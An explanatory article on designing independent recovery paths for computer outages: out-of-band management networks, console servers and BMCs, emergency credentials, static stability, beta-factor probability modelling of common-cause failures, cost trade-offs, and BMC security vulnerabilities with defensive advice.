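# Keeping recovery paths independent: out-of-band access, emergency credentials and static stability

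## What a recovery path is and why it can fail with the system

When a large computer system fails, engineers usually repair it remotely. They open a monitoring page, log in, and send a corrected setting to a machine. The recovery path consists of the networks, logins and tools that let them see, reach and change the failed system, and the colleagues who know how it works. Parts of this path often run on the same system, so one fault can both stop a service and remove the means of restoring it. Facebook (2021) described this happening in its October 2021 outage, when engineers lost their normal and emergency connections to the data centres at the same time.

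Engineers guard against losing the recovery path along with the system by using separate management networks, separate consoles, emergency logins, and a design principle called static stability. A hypothetical example shows what these are for.

### An invented outage

Suppose a retailer runs its website from two data centres and manages both over one company network. An engineer working from home sends out a routing change, which tells the routers where to pass traffic, but one line is wrong. Within seconds the routers stop passing traffic to the servers, and the website goes offline. The servers are still running, and restoring the old line would be enough to fix the problem.

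She opens the monitoring page to find out what has failed, but it does not load because its server is in one of the data centres. From her desk, she cannot tell whether a server is dead or cut off. She suspects the routing change and turns to the deployment tool, which can undo recent changes but also runs in the data centre.

She keeps a copy of the tool on her laptop for such days. It starts, then requires a login. The login request goes to the company's identity provider, which checks who users are and lets them into other systems. The identity provider sits behind the same routers, so the request times out after a minute.

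The direct fix is to connect to a router and type the correction by hand. But her remote connection enters through a gateway on the company network, and the gateway can no longer reach the router. Even if it could, the router would check her password with the identity provider. She tries the second data centre, which holds a full copy of the deployment tool and the login service, but she can't reach it either because the faulty change went to the routers at both sites at once.

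In the end she drives to the nearer site, plugs a cable into the router, and logs in with an old local password that a colleague happens to remember. The correction takes ten seconds, but by then the outage has lasted two hours.

### Control plane, data plane and the circle between them

In this story, one line of configuration was wrong. The engineer could not use the monitoring page, the deployment tool, the identity provider or the gateway, even though all four still worked.

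Two terms from network engineering help explain why. *Static stability using Availability Zones*, an article by the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines the control plane as the machinery that makes changes to a system and carries them to where they take effect. The data plane is the daily work of the system's parts. When an AWS customer starts a virtual server, the control plane finds a physical machine for it, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk and issues credentials. Once the server is running, the data plane carries its traffic and reads and writes its disk. In the retailer's case, the deployment tool belongs to the control plane, and the routers passing traffic belong to the data plane.

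AWS expects the control plane to fail more often than the data plane because it has more moving parts. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than 100 serious failures in Google's networks and found them spread evenly over the data plane, the control plane and the management plane, which it counts separately. Roughly two thirds of the failures were therefore outside the data plane, the part that carries traffic, which is consistent with AWS's expectation.

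The retailer's control plane sent a bad instruction, the data plane carried it out, and the control plane could then send a good one only through the data plane. This is a circular dependency, in which repairing A requires B and B requires A. GitHub has a real one because it stores its source code on its own code-hosting site. If the site went down, engineers could not fetch the code needed to repair it, so the company keeps a mirror of the code elsewhere, along with ready-built earlier versions.

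That circular dependency is easy to see, but others are harder to spot. GitHub's engineers describe a database failure that stops the site from serving software releases, and a repair script that must run on each database machine. If the script tries to download a tool from GitHub, it fails at once. If it uses a tool already on the machine's disk, it may hang because the tool checks GitHub for updates each time it starts. The script may also call another internal service that tries to download something from GitHub. In the last two cases, the script itself contains no reference to GitHub.

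### Why a second copy may not help

The retailer had a backup for everything, but the backups failed along with the originals. This is called a common-cause failure, which the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". A circular dependency is a different problem that often occurs alongside it, and is the reason nobody could bring back either the originals or the backups.

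Nuclear engineers have studied this problem because reactors depend on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, draws on events at American plants between 1980 and 1995. It uses the term "coupling factor" for whatever exposes several components to the same cause of failure. Identical machines may share a defective design, or one calibration procedure may give the wrong setting for a whole set of valves. Contaminated fuel may disable every emergency generator on a site, and in one recorded case staff drained the fuel tanks of all the emergency generators at once to test the fuel. Spare generators do not protect against these shared failures, which are rarer than independent ones. For emergency generators, the records hold 131 common-cause events, including partial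 ones, and 1,346 independent failures.

Redundant computer systems can also fail together. Two copies of a program contain the same bug. Two deployment tools in different cities both become unusable if they depend on the same identity provider to log users in and it fails. Operators can lose access to two data centres at once if they reach both through a single network. Faulty configuration may be the most common shared cause, because companies build systems so that one change can go everywhere quickly. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis et al., 2025) sorted a year of outage reports from Microsoft's and Google's clouds by stated cause. Configuration errors were the most common cause, and they led by a wide margin among outages that hit several regions. AWS protects its virtual servers against this by staggering updates, so that two Availability Zones (physically separate groups of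 data centres) in the same region receive a given piece of software on different days.

Even without a shared cause of failure, the switch to a spare can itself fail. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) examined 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services and asked why they still happened when redundancy was everywhere. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Paper Review* (2016), it concludes that avoiding a single point of failure takes both spare parts and a flawless chain of recovery, beginning with complete detection of the failure. The recovery path is the part of that chain that people use when the automatic part has not worked.

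### Three losses and four practices

The retailer's engineer had three separate problems. She could not see the fault because the monitoring page was down. She could not reach the equipment because the gateway was cut off. She could not make the change, even from a program on her own laptop, because the deployment tool and the identity provider were down. A company can solve one of these problems and still be stopped by another. An outside monitoring service would have alerted her within a minute that both sites were unreachable, but she would still have had to drive. A working line to the router would have been useless without a password that the router accepted.

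Recovery is harder when people lose their means of communication. In *Design for Recovery*, a chapter on Google's practice, Joyner, McCune and colleagues advise responders to choose a chat system with as few dependencies as possible, and point out that even telephone conference lines increasingly run over the internet. An outage can also cut off contact with customers. *AID* (2021), a paper on dependencies between cloud services, surveys AWS outages, including one in which AWS could not notify customers in the normal way because the notification service relied on a login service affected by the same outage. Dependencies between services slowed the recovery in three of the outages surveyed.

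An out-of-band management network is a second network for administering equipment, independent of the one that carries ordinary traffic. It mainly helps responders reach equipment when they can't do so over the ordinary network. If it also carries monitoring data, they can still monitor the system.

Separate consoles similarly let engineers reach a single machine when its own network connection or operating system has failed. A console server connects to the serial ports of other machines so that an engineer can read their text output and type commands. A baseboard management controller is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that can inspect, restart or reinstall the server.

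A break-glass credential is a powerful login that an organisation keeps for emergencies, so that staff can still make changes when the normal login system fails. Joyner and colleagues conclude that such a credential cannot come from the organisation's single sign-on service, unless the organisation has a version of that service with very few dependencies.

A statically stable system keeps doing what it was doing when something it depends on fails, without needing any change. This reduces how much responders have to change during the failure, so losing the ability to make changes does less harm. Unlike out-of-band access and emergency credentials, static stability gives responders no new way to see, reach or change anything. According to AWS's *Static stability*, the most reliable recovery mechanisms are those that need the fewest changes. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* applies this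 idea to a failing Availability Zone: responders first stop sending work there, using only the data plane, and then attempt the changes that need the control plane.

### What kinds of evidence exist

The case for these practices rests on probability models, design documents, outage reports, drills and audits. They are good for different things.

Probability models can estimate the value of a second path, but the estimate depends heavily on how independently the two paths fail. If they share a cause of failure that the model omits, a classical reliability calculation "may dangerously underestimate risk", according to the University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*. To measure how much shared causes matter in models that include them, NRC staff took risk studies of five nuclear plants, set every common-cause term to zero, and recalculated the expected frequency of core damage. It fell by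 about a third on average, with a range from 12% at one plant to 59% at another. The staff acknowledged that the studies left out some common causes and some systems, so even these figures cover only the shared failures that the studies included.

Design documents, such as the AWS articles and the Google chapter, are the best source on how a mechanism works, but they are weak evidence that it works in practice because they record what the designers intended. For example, AWS writes that it designed the data plane of its virtual servers to keep running when the control plane has trouble. That statement doesn't show how often the design has worked, and it comes from the company that sells the servers.

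Outage reports show what broke, in what order, and what responders tried. Their main weakness is selection bias, because an emergency login that works may turn a disaster into a short interruption that may never be publicly reported. Readers can therefore find failures in these reports but cannot calculate from them how often recovery paths succeed. Collections built from the news, like the one Gunawi and colleagues partly relied on, also over-represent outages large enough to make headlines.

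The company at fault often writes such a report itself, and companies vary a great deal in what they disclose. Talluri and colleagues compared operators' status pages with complaints from users. Most of the major failures they checked appeared in both, but there was little overlap across all failures, and operators rated most failures as minor while users' reports suggested more serious problems. In the data for 2020, AWS gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, considered nine cloud services for a public collection of incident reports and dropped three because most of their reports contained too little about causes and remedies. They judged AWS's reports thorough but found only 17 of them. AWS appears to explain a few outages at length and most hardly at all. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud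 Incident Reports* (2026) lists the shortage of detailed causes from AWS and Google's cloud as one of the limits on its analysis.

In a drill, people respond to a simulated failure, which can reveal a forgotten password or a confusing instruction that no diagram would show. Drills cover only the failures that their planners thought of. Facebook had long rehearsed the loss of an entire region, which helped it restart safely in 2021, but it had never simulated the loss of the network joining all its data centres. A drill can also test equipment under easier conditions than a real emergency. NRC staff give the example of a motor-operated valve that works in a test but fails in a real emergency, when there is high pressure across it.

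Audits and inspections can find a shared weakness before anyone needs the equipment. These checks and routine tests uncovered the vast majority of the common-cause events in the NRC's records, most commonly when a check found a defect in one component and the plant then found the same defect in its twin. But reviewers tend to find what they know to look for. GitHub used to make each team responsible for checking its own deployment scripts for circular dependencies, and many went unnoticed until an incident. A person can read a script line by line and still miss that one of the tools it starts will check for an update before running.

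## What probability says about separate paths and testing

A recovery path can be missing during an outage for two reasons. The outage may have disabled it, as the bad routing change cut the retailer's engineer off from her routers, or it may have been broken already without anyone noticing. Write β for the share of outages that also disable the path, and q for the chance that the path was already broken when the outage began. The chance u that responders have no access is then

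u = β + (1 − β)q

A share β of outages disables the recovery path even if it was working beforehand. In the remaining 1 − β, responders can use the path only if it was already working. If one outage in ten disables the path, and the path is already broken a fifth of the time, the probability u that responders can't use it during an outage is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

A company lowers β by giving the recovery path its own cables, power and logins. It lowers q by testing the path and repairing the faults it finds. u cannot fall below β, however often the company tests.

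### Where the beta factor comes from

The symbol β comes from the beta-factor model of reliability engineering, which Fleming introduced in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). For a group of duplicate components, such as pumps, the model divides each component's failure rate λ into a part (1 − β)λ, which affects that component alone, and a part βλ, which comes from shared causes and disables the whole group.

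Suppose a plant has two such pumps and one has just failed. The cause was shared with probability β, in which case the other pump has failed too. Otherwise the cause was local, and the other pump is down only if it failed by itself, which has probability q. The probability that the other pump is down is therefore β + (1 − β)q, the same expression as for the recovery path.

β describes either pump equally well because the pumps are alike, but a website differs from its recovery path. Here β therefore counts only outages of the website, and q includes faults that break the path alone. The formula also treats the path as either working or lost, whereas a real outage might leave it slow or able to reach only half the routers.

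### Faults in a path nobody uses

Engineers who use a path every day notice a fault within hours and fix it, but a fault in an unused path stays hidden until somebody tests the path or needs it. Designers of industrial safety equipment face the same problem with shutdown valves that may sit idle for years. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the standard result for this problem in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*.

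Assume that faults arise at a constant rate of λ per year, and that a test has just found the path working. The chance that it is broken t years later is 1 − e^(−λt). An outage could come at any moment before the next test, so q is the average of that chance over the interval T between tests:

q = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

When λT is small, this is close to λT/2. The chance of a fault during the interval is then about λT, and a fault is equally likely to come early or late, so on average it lasts for half the interval. When a yearly test finds a dead path, the path has been dead for about six months on average.

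### A separate path against a shared one

Some invented figures show how the two terms trade off. Suppose a company's engineers reach their equipment over the ordinary company network, and half of all outages take that network down. The engineers use it daily, so q is practically zero and u is 0.50.

The alternative is a separate path that only one outage in twenty disables, so β is 0.05. Nobody normally uses it, and it develops a fault once every five years on average (λ = 0.2). Testing it every quarter gives a q of about 0.025 and a u of about 0.07. Testing it once a year raises q to 0.094 and u to 0.14. At either interval, the separate path is far better than the shared one.

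If the tests stop, the advantage shrinks. About three years and two months after the last test, the separate path is no more likely to work in an outage than the shared one. For an outage at five years, the chance that the separate path is broken is 0.63 and u is 0.65, higher than for the shared path. Averaged over the five years, u is 0.40.

This comparison assumes that responders rely on one path or the other. If the company keeps both, responders lose access only when both are unavailable, so u can't exceed 0.50 even if the second path is neglected. How much the second path helps depends on how often both paths fail in the same outage. If every outage that disables the separate path also disables the shared one, u with quarterly tests is 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.025, or about 0.06. If outages disable the two paths independently, it is 0.50 × 0.07, or just under 0.04. Five years after the last test,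 u is about 0.33 under either assumption.

The first assumption is the safer one, because an outage bad enough to disable the separate path will usually have disabled the ordinary network too. On that assumption, outages that disable both paths account for more than four fifths of the remaining risk. Lundteigen and Rausand get a similar result for a safety system that works as long as two of its three channels do. With yearly tests and a β of 10%, shared causes contribute about 87% of that system's unavailability.

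### Slow repairs and incomplete tests

The formula for q assumes that someone repairs a fault as soon as a test finds it. Lundteigen and Rausand account for repair time by adding a term roughly equal to the fault rate multiplied by the average time a repair takes. If a broken emergency line waits two months for a technician, that term is 0.2 × 1/6, or 0.033. This is more than the 0.025 from waiting for the next quarterly test, so the company would gain more by fixing the line promptly than by testing it more often.

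Tests also miss some faults. An emergency login that works on an ordinary day may still fail when the identity provider is down. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the fault rate into a part that the test reveals and a part that it never does. The probability of a fault that the test can reveal returns to zero after each test, while the probability of one that it can't keeps growing. Suppose the quarterly test catches four fifths of faults. Five years after the last complete check, u is about 0.24, compared with 0.07 if the test were perfect.

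Some defects are present from the first day, such as a firewall rule that blocks the emergency line from the router it is meant to reach. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the unavailability of equipment on standby as Q₀ + (1 − Q₀)λT/2, where Q₀ is the chance of a defect that the tests do not check for. This has the same form as the formula for u, with Q₀ in place of β, and Q₀ likewise sets a floor that routine testing can't lower.

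The MIT notes also count testing time as downtime, which limits how often testing is worthwhile. For a path that has one fault every five years and is tied up for two hours by each test, the best interval is about 17 days. Quarterly testing is therefore far from too frequent, and many tests of a login or a console don't take the path out of service at all.

### When a separate path pays for itself

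The yearly value of a better path is the product of four numbers:

value per year = outages per year × reduction in u × hours saved × cost per hour

"Hours saved" means how much sooner an outage ends when responders have access. Replacing the shared path with the separate one, tested quarterly, cuts u by 0.43. If the company has one serious outage every two years and access saves 12 hours, the change saves 0.5 × 0.43 × 12, or about 2.6 hours of outage a year. If the path costs $50,000 a year to run, it breaks even when an hour of outage costs about $19,500. A large online shop may lose more than that in an hour, but a small firm probably doesn't.

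The same calculation applies to testing. Going from yearly to quarterly tests saves a further 0.4 hours (24 minutes) of outage a year. If the three extra tests cost $1,000 each, they break even when an hour of outage costs about $7,600. On these figures, a company that can justify the path can easily justify testing it quarterly.

Twelve hours is a generous assumption. The retailer's engineer was offline for two hours in all, and if the separate path saved two hours per outage, it would break even only if downtime cost about $117,000 an hour. Doubling the hours saved doubles the path's value, so outage length matters as much as anything in the probability model.

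The separate path saves an average of 2.6 hours a year, but that comes from saving 12 hours about once every five years. In the other years, the company pays for the line and the tests and sees no return, which makes them easy to cut.

If the company also keeps the shared path, the separate one saves slightly more time, between 2.6 and 2.8 hours a year. Keeping both makes a larger difference when testing lapses. Five years after the last test, a company relying on the separate path alone is losing 0.9 hours a year compared with never having switched, while one that kept both is still gaining about an hour a year.

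### Why β is hard to know

A company can measure the fault rate λ because every test of every path adds an observation. If each of 20 sites has a separate line, and each line develops a fault once every five years on average, tests will find about four faults a year. Only outages provide information about β, and there are few of them.

A company that has one serious outage every two years has five in a decade. Suppose the separate path survived all five. That would happen 77% of the time if β were 0.05, but also 33% of the time if β were 0.2. By the usual 95% standard, five survivals rule out only values of β above 0.45. To show by the same standard that β is below 0.05, the company would need 59 outages without losing the separate path, which would take about 118 years, and its systems will have changed many times before then. Pooling other companies' published outages adds data, but selection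 bias in outage reports would make β look too high.

Industries with thousands of identical parts have more data. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with operating staff. They proposed β values between 11% and 20%, depending on the type of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. They say the earlier figures were based mostly on expert judgement and values borrowed from the nuclear industry, and conclude that predictions for redundant safety systems may have been too optimistic.

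Even this evidence rests on few failures in places. A population of 5,921 fire detectors produced 65 dangerous hidden failures, and common-cause events accounted for 19 of them. Some installations also had no common-cause events for certain equipment, while others had a great many. An industry average may therefore be a poor guide to any one site, so Hauge and colleagues supply checklists for adjusting it.

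The shared portion also depends on how failures are counted. Suppose the records for a set of paired pumps show ten events in which one pump failed and one event in which both did. The shared portion is 1 in 11, or 9%, if engineers count events, and 2 in 12, or 17%, if they count failed pumps. Engineers use both methods, and the right one depends on how the plants tested their pumps, which the records often omit.

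NRC staff, working with the Idaho National Laboratory, warn that modelling uncertainties could also, in some cases, overstate the potential for common-cause failure. One of the two areas they single out is deciding which components belong in the same group. None of these percentages applies directly to routers and logins, because they describe valves and detectors. The Norwegian study is still relevant because it found that the accepted figures were two to four times too low when checked against records, and a company's own guess about its emergency network has usually had no such check.

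One way to improve the guess at β is to build it up from causes. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a technique for nuclear plants that explicitly includes the causes of failure in the common-cause estimate. (The alpha factor is a later relative of β that records how many components each event took out.) A rough version for a recovery path needs only a short list of causes. For example, half of outages might come from network configuration and disable the path 2% of the time, 30% from software faults that disable it 1% of the time, and 20% from a loss of site power that disables it 20% of the time. β would then be 0.010 + 0.003 + 0.040, or about 0.05. The inputs are still guesses, but engineers can argue about them one at a time, and the list shows where to spend money. In this example, three quarters of β comes from power, so a battery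 for the console would reduce it more than a second line would.

Since β will remain uncertain, the table gives the answer for several values. The other assumptions are the same as in the example: a shared path with u = 0.50, one fault every five years on the separate path, one outage every two years, 12 hours saved, and a running cost of $50,000 a year.

| β of the separate path | u, tested quarterly | u, tested yearly | u, five years after last test | Hours saved a year, tested quarterly | Break-even cost of an outage hour |
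|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 2.8 | $17,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 2.6 | $19,500 |
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 2.0 | $25,300 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1.1 | $45,600 |

The decision to build the path is fairly robust to error in the estimate of β. If β is 0.15, three times the company's estimate of 0.05, the break-even cost rises by less than a third. If β is 0.30, the break-even cost more than doubles, and the path may no longer be good value.

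The best next step depends more on β. When β is 0.01, moving from yearly to quarterly tests cuts the chance of being without access by two thirds. When β is 0.30, the same change cuts it by about an eighth, and the company would do better to look for what the path still shares with the network it backs up.

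## Out-of-band networks and separate consoles

Wiring largely determines how often an outage disables the recovery path along with the system. An out-of-band network is separate from the system only to the extent that it has its own ports, switches, outside line, power and logins.

### The layers of a separate network

The simplest form of out-of-band access is the serial port, a socket on most routers and switches that carries plain text over its own cable. It needs no network address or routing, so it still works when a router's network settings are wrong. A console server lets engineers use these ports remotely. tobrunet.ch's *You have an out-of-band management network, haven't you?*, a talk for Swiss network operators, recommends a console server as a last resort, because a router's network management port can fail too. Engineers can also use the console server to watch a machine start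 up or to configure a router that has lost all its settings.

Most business servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC). Prestwich (2015), in *Out-of-Band Remote Computer Recovery Concepts and Strategies*, explains that the BMC draws power from circuits that stay live when the rest of the server is off. An engineer can use it to see the server's screen and send it keystrokes remotely. Many BMCs can also make a disk image on the engineer's laptop appear to the server as a local drive, so she can start repair tools or reinstall the operating system. Some BMCs limit the speed of this transfer, which makes a full reinstallation slow.

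Management switches and routers join these ports into a network. Cisco's white paper *Out of Band Best Practices* (2025) recommends two management routers, two management switches and a console server at every site. Each device should have two power supplies on separate circuits, and each router should have at least two lines to other sites, following different physical routes. Management traffic should never pass through the equipment being managed.

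Engineers disagree about how elaborate this network should be. In Cisco's design, the management routers exchange routing information so traffic can get around a failed link. The website tobrunet.ch advises against routing protocols here because they can fail and engineers can misconfigure them, and Prestwich would avoid even configurable switches where possible. A company with two sites can manage with fixed routes, but with fifty, somebody would have to rewrite them by hand whenever a line failed, possibly during an outage.

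The management network also needs a way in from outside. tobrunet.ch recommends a line from a different internet provider, or a mobile modem, which doesn't depend on the data centre's cables. The last layer is the supporting services, such as login and name lookup (which turns a machine's name into its network address). Cisco recommends dedicating these services to the management network or at least making them reachable from inside it. In case name lookup fails, tobrunet.ch suggests assigning addresses in a regular pattern, so that an engineer can work out a device's address from its type and location.

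### From a laptop to a dead router

The retailer's engineer had to drive to the data centre because every way in led through the broken routers. With an out-of-band network she could have made the same repair from home:

1. She connects her laptop to the internet through her home line and opens a VPN, an encrypted tunnel, to a gateway at the site. The gateway has its own line from a second carrier. She uses a numeric address from a file on her laptop, because the company's name lookup service is behind the failed routers.
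2. The gateway checks her password and second factor against a login server on the management network. She then logs in to a jump server, the only machine there that may open connections to the equipment.
3. She tries the router's management port and gets no answer, because the bad change has also broken the settings of that port.
4. She connects to the console server and selects the socket with the router's serial cable in it. The router's text prompt appears, just as it would if she were standing beside it with a cable.
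5. The router can't reach the company's identity provider, so she logs in with an emergency account stored on the router itself.
6. She restores the old line of configuration, and traffic starts to flow.

If the router had frozen and its serial port had stopped responding too, she could have turned the router off and on with a remotely controlled power strip, then used the console server to watch it restart.

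The faulty change could not affect any of the equipment she used to reach the router. Many companies own most of the same kinds of equipment but have connected some of it in a way that would have kept her from getting there.

### Networks that only look separate

Some servers give the BMC its own network socket, with its own cable to a management switch. On others, as a common shortcut, the BMC shares the server's ordinary socket, so one cable and one switch port carry both kinds of traffic. If that switch fails, or someone blocks the port by mistake, engineers lose the server and its BMC together. The security researcher Moore (2026) points out in *Lights Out* that sharing is also a security problem, because the BMC is then behind access rules meant for the server. The board's designer usually chose the arrangement years before anyone planned the network, and on some machines an administrator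 can change it with a single command. Someone therefore has to check the back of the server and its settings to confirm that the BMC has a separate connection, even if the network diagram shows two cables.

Another shortcut is to run the management network as a virtual network (VLAN) over production switches. VLAN labels keep different groups' traffic apart on shared equipment. This is a reasonable way to keep ordinary users away from management ports, but both groups still depend on the same switches and cables. For example, an overloaded link slows or blocks every VLAN that crosses it (tobrunet.ch). If half of all outages take down the production network, they take down this management network too, so β in the earlier calculation is close to 0.5. The Canadian operator Rogers had a management network that relied on its production core, and lost both in its 2022 outage.

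A console server can have the same weakness if its own network cable is plugged into one of the switches it manages over serial. When that switch fails, the serial connection to it still works, but nobody outside the building can use it. Cisco's design avoids this by connecting the console server to the management routers and switches.

Logins are easier to overlook because they don't appear in the cabling. Cisco recommends checking VPN users against a central directory, such as Microsoft's Active Directory, to make accounts easier to manage and audit. If that directory is the company's main one and runs on the production network, the engineer is stuck at the second step of her repair. *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with five partner agencies in December 2024, recommends a central login server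 for network equipment that has no link to the main corporate identity store. CISA recommends this for security, but the separation also helps in an outage. Cisco contributed to that guidance, and its own paper says supporting services should be reachable within the management network, so a company can follow both documents by keeping a separate directory there.

### A checklist of hidden dependencies

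Most shared parts don't show on a network diagram. These questions cover the likeliest ones:

- Do the two outside lines share a duct, a building entrance or a patch panel? Different carriers often rent fibre from each other.
- Does the mobile modem use the company's main carrier? Cisco suggests that telecoms operators could manage remote cell sites over their own private mobile networks, but such a link may fail along with the operator's core.
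- Do the modem, console server and management switches have a power supply that survives the loss of the production feed?
- Does the VPN gateway check logins, or send second-factor codes, through a system that the outage would stop?
- Does any step need name lookup, or a certificate that could expire without anyone noticing?
- Do both networks run the same firmware? tobrunet.ch recommends equipment from different makers or, failing that, different firmware releases, so that one bug is less likely to affect both.
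- Can one configuration tool push a change to both networks at once?
- Where are the wiring lists, addresses and instructions? Engineers need a copy on their laptops or with an outside host.
- Does reinstalling a server need the production network? Prestwich notes that the usual method of starting a server from a network image doesn't work over a dedicated management port. Some software also needs to contact its maker over the internet to renew its licence after a reinstallation.

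### Google's scattered racks

A management network that runs from one central operations room is also vulnerable because engineers may be unable to reach it. Joyner and colleagues describe how Google avoids relying on such a room, with racks in many parts of the world that each hold a self-contained set of critical services. The racks are meant to provide remote access control, local communications and alternative networking even when the company's global systems are down.

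In a worldwide outage, each rack should still be within reach of some responders. They repair the services on the racks they can reach, then use those services to reach more racks. They can start before the whole network is restored, even if they can't speak to colleagues on another continent.

This approach makes coordination harder. Responders in one region may not know where the company needs them most, and responders in different regions may make incompatible repairs. Joyner and colleagues accept these risks and say only that the approach "may meaningfully accelerate recovery". They reserve the special racks for times when normal access has failed completely. They generally advise recovering systems with the tools that engineers use every day, because people know those tools and notice when they break.

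Smaller companies can adopt part of this approach. tobrunet.ch recommends a separate management network in each data centre, with an additional link between them that neither network depends on. Cloudflare likewise makes each out-of-band network accessible only within its own data centre. A company with two sites could put a small server at each, holding a local login service, the wiring lists and the last good configuration of every router. If it lost one site, the other would still have its management tools.

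### What a second network costs

Published prices are scarce. Prestwich observed in 2015 that manufacturers promoting their own products wrote most of the literature on out-of-band management. Cisco's paper contains no cost figures, but it lists five devices per site (two routers, two switches and a console server), so a company with ten sites would have 50 more devices to install, monitor and repair. With two lines per router, it would also need at least 20 circuits between sites.

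If each circuit costs $500 a month, the circuits alone cost $120,000 a year, well over the $50,000 in the earlier break-even example. A single mobile modem at each site, at $50 a month, would cost $6,000 a year in total. These prices are invented, but the gap between the two designs is real and comes mostly from the circuits. A slow mobile link is enough for a company that only needs to type corrections into a router, but a company that expects to reinstall hundreds of servers remotely needs more capacity.

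Cisco suggests saving money by reusing retired production equipment that still has a support contract. This makes sense for a network with modest needs, but it is in tension with tobrunet.ch's advice on diversity, because the retired equipment probably runs the same family of software as the production network and may have the same bugs.

Staff time is harder to cut. Staff have to patch the second network, and patching BMCs can be awkward because the firmware comes from the server's maker. When researchers reported BMC flaws, Cloudflare had to check with its manufacturers which firmware versions were vulnerable, then test and install a fix across its fleet. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) advises companies to make one team clearly responsible for BMC security, since otherwise the infrastructure and security teams may each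 leave it to the other. Joyner and colleagues add that companies need to track the versions and settings of standby equipment as carefully as those of live equipment, to avoid discovering a bug in it during a recovery.

One easy measure is to use the second network for routine work, as tobrunet.ch suggests. Routine use tests the network, and engineers will already know how to log in when an outage comes.

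### When in-band management is enough

In-band management costs almost nothing extra because the network already reaches every device. Prestwich recommends weighing three things before building a separate management network: how likely a faulty network device is to cut off the equipment behind it, how much the extra equipment costs, and how much the extra access points increase the security risk. Networks whose settings change often are the best candidates, because each change could introduce a mistake.

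The same calculation might give the opposite answer for a chain of small shops. Suppose each shop has one serious outage every five years, and remote access would end it four hours sooner. With the same improvement in access as in the earlier example (0.43), a second path saves each shop about 0.34 hours of outage a year. A $6,000-a-year circuit then pays for itself only if an hour's outage costs the shop about $17,400, which is unlikely. A $600-a-year modem breaks even at about $1,700 an hour, which a busy shop might well lose. If even the modem is too expensive, the chain can use routers that automatically undo a change unless the engineer confirms it within a few minutes. This would have rescued the retailer, but it doesn't help when a router fails or a cable is cut.

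In-band management also has a start-up problem. *Split Architecture for Large Scale Wide Area Networks* (John, 2014), a report from an EU-funded project, covers networks in which a central controller determines where switches send traffic. A new switch that connects to its controller in-band needs a working route before it can receive instructions, but it normally gets that route from those instructions. The project proposed an automatic method for solving this problem. It also examined using in-band and out-of-band control networks together, so that each could back up the other.

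Keeping both paths is best if a company can afford them, as the earlier calculation showed. For the most important sites, Cisco recommends a third path, over a mobile or internet link with controllers in a public cloud. This protects against losing both of the others, but it adds a dependency on the cloud provider.

### A path into everything

The main objection to out-of-band access is that it gives attackers a route to every machine a company owns. Prestwich writes that anyone who can use it has the same power as someone standing in front of the equipment. An intruder who controls a BMC can restart the server, load a different operating system or replace firmware. Security software runs in the server's operating system, so it can't detect what the BMC is doing. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove the intruder, because the BMC keeps its software on a separate chip. Moore cites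 iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in 2021 in the BMCs of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers. It stayed in place by faking firmware upgrades.

For years this threat was better known to researchers than to most operators. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that let attackers remotely bypass the login in MegaRAC, the BMC software that AMI supplies to several server makers. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* reported a severity score of 10 out of 10 and confirmed that the flaw affected products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. An attacker could install malware, alter the firmware or damage the motherboard.

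AMI released patches the same month. In June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First* it was the first BMC flaw on that list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a deadline of 16 July to apply the maker's fix or, if none was available, stop using the product. Operators thus had about three months to patch before the public warning of attacks.

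More flaws followed in 2026. In April, Network World (2026) reported that Cisco had patched a flaw in its own BMC that gave remote attackers administrator access without a password. In August, Moore presented 123 confirmed findings in out-of-band equipment from 31 makers. Most require a valid login, but some don't. Moore scanned 125,430 out-of-band devices on the public internet. An attacker without a credential could take over 2.0% of them using only flaws known before his research, and 22.9% using the new flaws as well.

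Of the 130,448 devices in corporate inventories, 29.2% could be taken over without a credential, compared with 8.3% in the public sample. Nearly half of the internal devices also gave a password hash to anyone who asked, and an attacker could then try to crack it offline. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, because the public one includes many decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers and the corporate one isn't a random sample of companies. But they show that putting a BMC on an internal network is not enough if an intruder on that network can reach it. InfoQ raises the same concern about large GPU clusters, where thousands of servers may share one management network.

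This evidence is a strong argument against careless management networks, but a weaker one against having them at all. Servers come with BMCs whether or not the company builds a separate network, and leaving the BMCs on the production network puts them closer to attackers. Moore recommends a dedicated BMC port rather than a shared one. He would also switch off IPMI (the older control protocol responsible for the password leak), block the server's operating system from controlling its BMC, and set a different username and password on every device. Where possible, each device should have its own VLAN, so that an intruder in one BMC can't attack the others. VLANs are useful for this on management switches, even though they can't turn a production switch into a second network.

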